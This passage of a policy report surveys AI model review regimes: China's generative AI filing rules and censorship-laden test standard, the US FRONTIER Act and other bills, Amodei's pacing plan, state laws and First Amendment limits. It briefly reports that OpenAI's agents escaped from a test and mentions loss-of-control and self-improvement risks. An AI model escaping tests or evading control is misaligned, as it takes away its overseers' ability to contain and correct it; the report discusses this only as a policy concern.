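It is too early to say whether the Act has made any model safer, but it shows that a government can review models without keeping its review secret or requiring a licence. The NSA's threshold is classified, whereas any startup can look up the Act's threshold, its own duties and the maximum fine before training a model.

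### Who has to file in China

China's main rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The phrase is vague but easily covers a general chatbot, which millions of people may ask about the news.

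In China, a company with its own model applies through its local internet office and completes the filing with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model, such as a bank that adds a chatbot to its website, only has to register locally. In both cases, the finished app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

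Foreign companies have to file too. Apple completed a filing in November 2026 to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If a service based abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

Chinese law calls this a filing, but in practice it is closer to a licence. The cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, describes it as an entry procedure, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. The authorities can also order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation.

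The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 locally registered apps by 31 October 2026. At the end of 2025 there were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The national regulator completed 497 filings in those ten months, or about 50 a month. Filings are counted by service, and one company may have several, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

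Officials in Beijing, which had more filed models than any other city, cut the average approval time from four months to two by giving applicants individual guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Approval may take longer in other cities. Two months is twice the American 30-day window, yet Chinese developers have kept releasing models only months behind the best American ones.

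China's example shows that a licence can work at scale without stopping an industry, but it is less encouraging for licensing frontier models for safety. China's tests check a chatbot's answers to a thousand questions, which takes much less time and skill than finding out whether a model can break into a corporate network or help a specialist make a biological weapon.

### What the tests cover

A national standard describes the tests, and companies, officials and outside testers can all use it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. The organisations that drafted it include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Under the standard, a company builds three banks of questions and updates them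 at least once a month, and testers draw a random sample from each.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The list of 31 risks begins with eight violations of "socialist core values". Some are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. Others include terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. The second group covers discrimination. The main bank must contain at least 50 questions for each risk in these two groups, but only 20 for each of the other risks, such as breaches of privacy or copyright. The questions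 a model must refuse also come mainly from the first two groups.

The third test makes the political control much stronger. A company could pass the other two by training its model to refuse anything about politics. But the third test uses questions that a model should answer, and these have to include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. If a tester asks about a famine under Communist rule, a refusal may count against the model in the third test, while an answer that officials think harms the national image fails the first. The safest course for the developer is to train the model to repeat the official account.

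Before training a model, a company must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" material. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and update it weekly. The standard's English translators at Georgetown University doubt that China can enforce the strictest of these rules while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

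Some entries on the list, such as those on privacy and discrimination, would be uncontroversial in most countries. Their inclusion is part of the problem, because the same officials apply the same test to a leaked medical record and to criticism of the government. A company that needs those officials' approval has little reason to dispute how far the restrictions on criticism should extend. The regulator also has influence inside ByteDance and Alibaba through special management shares.

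An American or European licence would not have to work this way, because courts in both places protect speech and a legislature could limit the grounds for refusal to specific dangerous abilities. But any office that can hold back a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people will face requests to influence the chatbot's answers. The Chinese system is a good reason to write such a limit into the law from the start, since officials could otherwise stretch a word like "security" to cover criticism of themselves.

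### Catastrophic risks and open weights

None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, hacking or loss of human control. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as endangering national security or as prohibited content, but the standard has no test of how much a model could help someone make one.

The pass mark would also be unsuitable for such a test. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a company's bank were about nerve agents, a model could answer all of them correctly and in full and still comfortably pass, because they would make up only 2.5% of the bank. A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a single working recipe for a nerve agent could kill thousands of people.

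The main rules issued since then do not appear to have filled this gap. Measures announced in April 2026 and in force since July regulate AI companions and other services that imitate people. They cover, for example, the sharing of users' conversations with third parties (GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026)). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would govern what foreigners may receive.

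Export rules also matter for open-weight models. The 2023 measures regulate services offered to the mainland public, and publishing weights doesn't clearly count as one. A Chinese company that runs a public chatbot on those weights has to file or register it, but a user in Brazil who downloads them does not. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered with the authorities under a separate procedure for technology exports before releasing open weights. There is no public sign that this procedure includes a test for dangerous abilities. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and presented this as its own precaution.

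The 2023 measures also exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a highly capable model in its own research for a year without filing anything. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to control what the public reads, but it means the measures do not cover a model that escapes from a test, as OpenAI's agents did.

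Filing has not made registered services secure either. The police inspected filed and registered services during 2026 and reported on 6 December that more than 60% of the companies they checked had problems with the source, labelling or use of training data. More than 200 services had not followed the national cybersecurity grading rules. Attackers could extract personal information or internal passwords from some models. The police found that most operators had focused on reducing wrong outputs and had no reliable way to control where their data went.

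## Bills and company proposals for a review system set by Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had passed nothing comparable to the EU's AI Act or China's filing rules. Members had drafted several bills, and AI companies had proposed laws of their own. Nearly all would require more testing and disclosure. They differ on whether a government office could stop a model, and whether it could do so before release or only in an emergency.

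### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It grew out of their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June that also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

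The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its launch; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
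| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |

The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a company promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, but its test is ten easy questions. The company would pass the audit if it gave each model the test, but a competent verifier would tell it to write a better one.

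Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as they do their auditors under the White House Accord, but the bill has much better protections. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and must report at least every six months. Its reports go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold them. If a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, the verifier loses its licence unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix.

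The standard that verifiers apply is less impressive, because two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A verifier who expected a model to speed up cancer research could therefore accept a real chance that it would help someone start an epidemic.

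The bill doesn't require approval before release. A large developer may not build or run a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the registration section gives officials no power to reject a complete statement. According to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a section of the bill allows emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent. A developer could seek administrative review and limited court review, and could still bring constitutional claims.

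In the disclosure statement, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. If the government took 5% of OpenAI, the company would presumably have to name the government. Once OpenAI was publicly traded, it would have to name only owners of 50% or more. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to disclose any government holding.

The official in charge, a new under secretary for AI security, could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller models dangerous. The commerce secretary would appoint that official, so the Commerce Department, which owns shares in Intel and runs export controls, would also supervise the verifiers.

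*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

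### Bills that put the government in charge of testing

Other members of Congress want a public agency to do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to submit them to the Energy Department before release and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would face steep daily fines. As described there, the bill would require developers to take part in the tests before release, but not to pass them.

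Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs House work on the subject, also wants mandatory government review. He has said outside audits alone are not enough, according to amuse. OpenAI's lobbyists prefer the FRONTIER Act's approach. De Mooy says the narrower AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

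The most complete design for a government reviewer comes from outside Congress. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent agency built around CAISI. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release and could investigate an urgent threat within 72 hours. Its remedies would range from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute threat. Any restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadline for a written finding. Under these rules, officials worried about Fable 5 in June could have required a repair without taking the model away from everyone.

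### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Dario Amodei published his own outline on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. But he wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His outline, which would apply only to frontier companies, has five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
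2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A much more capable model can't help develop the next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
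5. The government blocks the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The second part of Amodei's plan is in effect a licensing system if officials must finish their tests before a model is launched; otherwise, it is a power to withdraw models already released. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column with a useful outline of the plan, says the blocking power would be subject to a defined administrative process. The fifth part is vaguer. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that Amodei proposes no thresholds and would leave them to an agency such as CAISI.

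The most original idea is the waiting period, which Amodei compares to a control rod that keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to its own models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the company finished a much stronger model on 1 March, its researchers could start using it to develop the next one on 15 March. Under a 90-day rule they would have to wait until 30 May, and people could study the model in the meantime.

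The wait would delay progress by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with older models. But it would be hard to enforce. An engineer might ask the new model to repair a program used for both safety work and ordinary training, and someone would have to decide which category the repair fell under. The rule would also have to apply to customers. Otherwise, a competitor could buy access to the new model and use it in its own research on the first day.

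Anthropic has accepted some delay without a law requiring it. It postponed the first and largest stage of its next model's training from November to January, and put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the six-week training delay "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

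The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but doubts that it is strong enough, because a company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law but gave regulators very little information. Representative Greg Casar thinks that slowing AI down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

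The table compares the FRONTIER Act with Amodei's and Rasser's proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's outline | Rasser's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for bigger companies | Frontier companies; thresholds left to an agency | Frontier models that raise national security concerns |
| Reviewer | Auditors and licensed private verifiers | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | Independent federal agency |
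| Power to block | Emergencies only | Release, training and internal use | Temporary restrictions, in proportion to the risk |
| Time limit | No waiting period before release | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build the next; can be extended | 30 days; 72 hours for emergencies |
| Appeal | Administrative review, limited court review | A defined administrative process | Court review |
| State law | Overrides some; the rewrite would override only weaker laws | States may be stricter | Not addressed |

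### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that such rules can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios column, quotes him. In August he had called a related proposal a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

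Sacks is right about fixed costs, for the reason that Peltzman gave about drug approval. But Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so a dentist's custom chatbot should be exempt. The criticism applies better to the FRONTIER Act, which counts the computing used for both the original training and any later fine-tuning towards its threshold. Read literally, the act could make a small company a frontier developer for adapting a very large open-weight model. The company would then have to publish a report and could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations. Congress could fix this by counting only the computing that the small company does itself.

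Sacks had made two other arguments in September, after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. One was that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to "go ahead". Anthropic has partly done so with its six-week delay. Amodei answers that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

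Sacks also argued that METR, the nonprofit with staff inside Anthropic, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that some early investors in Anthropic also fund campaigns for AI safety. Such ties are a good reason not to let a developer pick its own evaluator, although shared funders don't prove that an evaluator is biased and some overlap is likely because there are few experts. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would have a system assign evaluators to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The FRONTIER Act has no such system, though it requires verifiers to disclose their funding.

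Townhall also complained that Amodei's September essay ignored product liability, which makes a company pay more the more harm it does. He answered this in November, writing that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation to protect it from lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for that.

In reply to the charge of capture, Rasser argues that a formal agency could hardly be easier to capture than the process behind the June order, which depended on which executive could telephone which official. This is a persuasive criticism of the June process, but a permanent agency with licensing power could do more damage if an industry captured it.

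### State laws without approval

Several states have passed laws on frontier models, but none of the three best-known laws requires government approval before release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar publications and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

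A developer that complies with all three can release a model whenever it likes. The laws mainly help outsiders find out what a company promised and whether it kept its word. The White House publishes less than this about its own review. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. If companies do this, a state may receive an accurate document that has little influence on their decisions.

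The companies have moved closer to the states' position on whether federal law should override these laws. In June Anthropic accepted that Congress could replace state rules with federal ones that were at least as strict. Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. A federal minimum would protect the Illinois audits if Congress passed something weaker, but a developer might face three different deadlines for reporting the same incident. Congress could reduce the paperwork by having states accept a single federal form while letting them keep their own penalties and audit rules.

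### The case against licensing

Licensing could hurt new companies most, even those that would eventually pass. amuse imagines a market with only three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for an inspection. A startup with enough money for a year would have three months of funding left after its inspection, and might close even though no one had found a fault in its model. A cautious official would be slowest to approve open-weight models, because they can't be recalled.

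Size thresholds can protect most startups from this. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company needs a licensed verifier only after it has spent $10 billion on AI in three years. A deadline after which a company may release its model would protect the rest. These remedies do less for developers of open models, especially a rich one like Meta. The greater harm a mistake would do justifies some of their disadvantage, but the government should have to publish its reasons for refusing an open model, so that it couldn't use caution as an excuse to protect competitors with closed models.

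Sacks also thinks a slow approval system would let China win. He compares it to aircraft and drug approval, which can take years. Amodei himself estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a one-year review could eliminate it.

A 30-day review would do much less harm. If the United States were six months ahead and every model waited a month, its lead in released models would shrink to five months. The lead would not shrink further with each new model, because developers could work on the next one during the review. But the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's plan slows the research itself, so the losses could accumulate. He would compensate with stricter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres. That might work, but Congress would also need to pass and enforce those controls.

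Speed is also less useful if China can steal the results. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights. A licence that required good security could protect the American lead, even if it caused a delay of a few weeks.

Another objection is that officials don't know enough. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security said that governments are so far behind that they often don't know what questions to ask, and that badly informed rules could do harm. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, also presents the view of Jeff Hauser, who runs a group that monitors corporate influence, that AI companies should be regulated rather than write the regulations themselves. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30. An office that small could easily ask the wrong questions and approve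 a dangerous model, which would give people false reassurance.

The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this problem by having private experts judge the models. But Commerce would still have to decide whether every part of a verifier's plan was adequate, which takes much of the same knowledge. CAISI's evaluations so far suggest that a small office can do useful tests. The Institute for Progress estimates that a well-equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year, far less than the companies spend. The objection is a strong reason to hire people before granting a broad power to refuse models, but a weaker reason never to grant that power.

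Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, observed that Amodei writes at length about making AI systems trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could switch them off. A president could use a licence to punish a company that criticised him or to make a chatbot more flattering. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say new AI rules should avoid creating any regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

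Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed terms and require unclassified findings, conflict-of-interest rules and a date on which the law expires unless Congress renews it. These measures would help, though fixed terms would do little to protect the leaders if courts let the president dismiss them anyway. The administration already has strong informal power over releases, as it showed in June. The best argument for a statute is that it could limit this power as well as create a new one. To do that, it would have to bar officials from using export controls or private requests to get around the formal review. Without such a ban, companies could have to satisfy officials outside the formal review as well as pass it.

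### When a review restrains speech

A licensing law would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. They haven't settled how far First Amendment protection applies to AI models.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use it to write, but not its weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence to publish an encryption program. A district court treated his source code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The appeals court also distinguished source code from object code, which gives instructions to a machine. Model weights look more like object code, because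 people can't read them as an argument. But the Supreme Court never ruled on the case, and the case doesn't bind other courts.

The legality of a review would depend largely on what the reviewer tested. A rule against releasing a model that can take over a hospital's network mainly concerns what the model does. An American court would almost certainly strike down a rule against releasing a model that criticises the president, because that rule restricts what the model says. Some cases fall in between, such as a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus, because an explanation is speech even when it could help someone commit murder.

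If a court treated a licence as a restraint on speech, the law could still survive with adequate procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that the censor must decide or go to court within a short, fixed period, that a judge must rule promptly, and that the censor must prove the film is unprotected. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the court held that a permit scheme unrelated to the content of speech needs only clear standards for officials and court review of refusals.

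If the review became compulsory, a secret threshold would fare badly under either case, because a developer can't show a judge that an official misapplied a standard the developer has never seen. The agency Rasser proposes would do much better, since it would have a deadline and issue written findings, and the government would bear the burden of proof. Secrecy about research results would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

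Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency's decisions of great economic and political importance. Rasser notes that this doctrine was central when the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and that Legion, the startup that sued over Fable 5, relied on it too. Mark and Scher think the doctrine means that licensing frontier models would require a new act. So an agency probably can't use a general power over exports or national defence to create a licensing system, although a company may lose months of sales before a court rules against the agency.

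### The new Congress

Congress's oversight in 2026 was mostly hearings and letters after the event, such as the July hearing on the order against Anthropic. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to regulate. On September 29, the day of the Accord, one senator's objection stopped a bill for mandatory safety reviews, because the Senate can skip its normal procedure and pass a bill at once only if nobody objects.

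The election on 3 November gave Democrats control of the committees from January, when they will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, data centres and government surveillance, and that Democrats and outside groups also want to know what AI companies disclose about safety incidents.

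A congressional committee could subpoena the framework under Executive Order 14409 and the messages naming trusted partners, which public-records requests have not obtained, and could read classified parts in private. It could also ask why the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments, as De Mooy describes. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions as commerce secretary. The inquiry is relevant to the FRONTIER Act because Lutnick would appoint the official who licenses the verifiers.

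Democrats have not agreed on who should lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and quickly investigate AI malfunctions.

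Passing a law will be harder than investigating. The FRONTIER Act and the other pending bills expire with the current Congress in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, including at least four Republicans if every Democrat supports it. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that a strong one would struggle to survive a veto.

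He expects wider support for narrower measures, such as better protection of model weights, whistleblower rights, incident reports to Congress and perhaps "kill switches" for shutting models down. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the yearly defence bill. In November, members of both parties were already trying to do this with limits on chip exports. A review system would be harder to add, because its deadlines, appeals and limits on officials need careful drafting, and a rushed amendment could easily leave them out.
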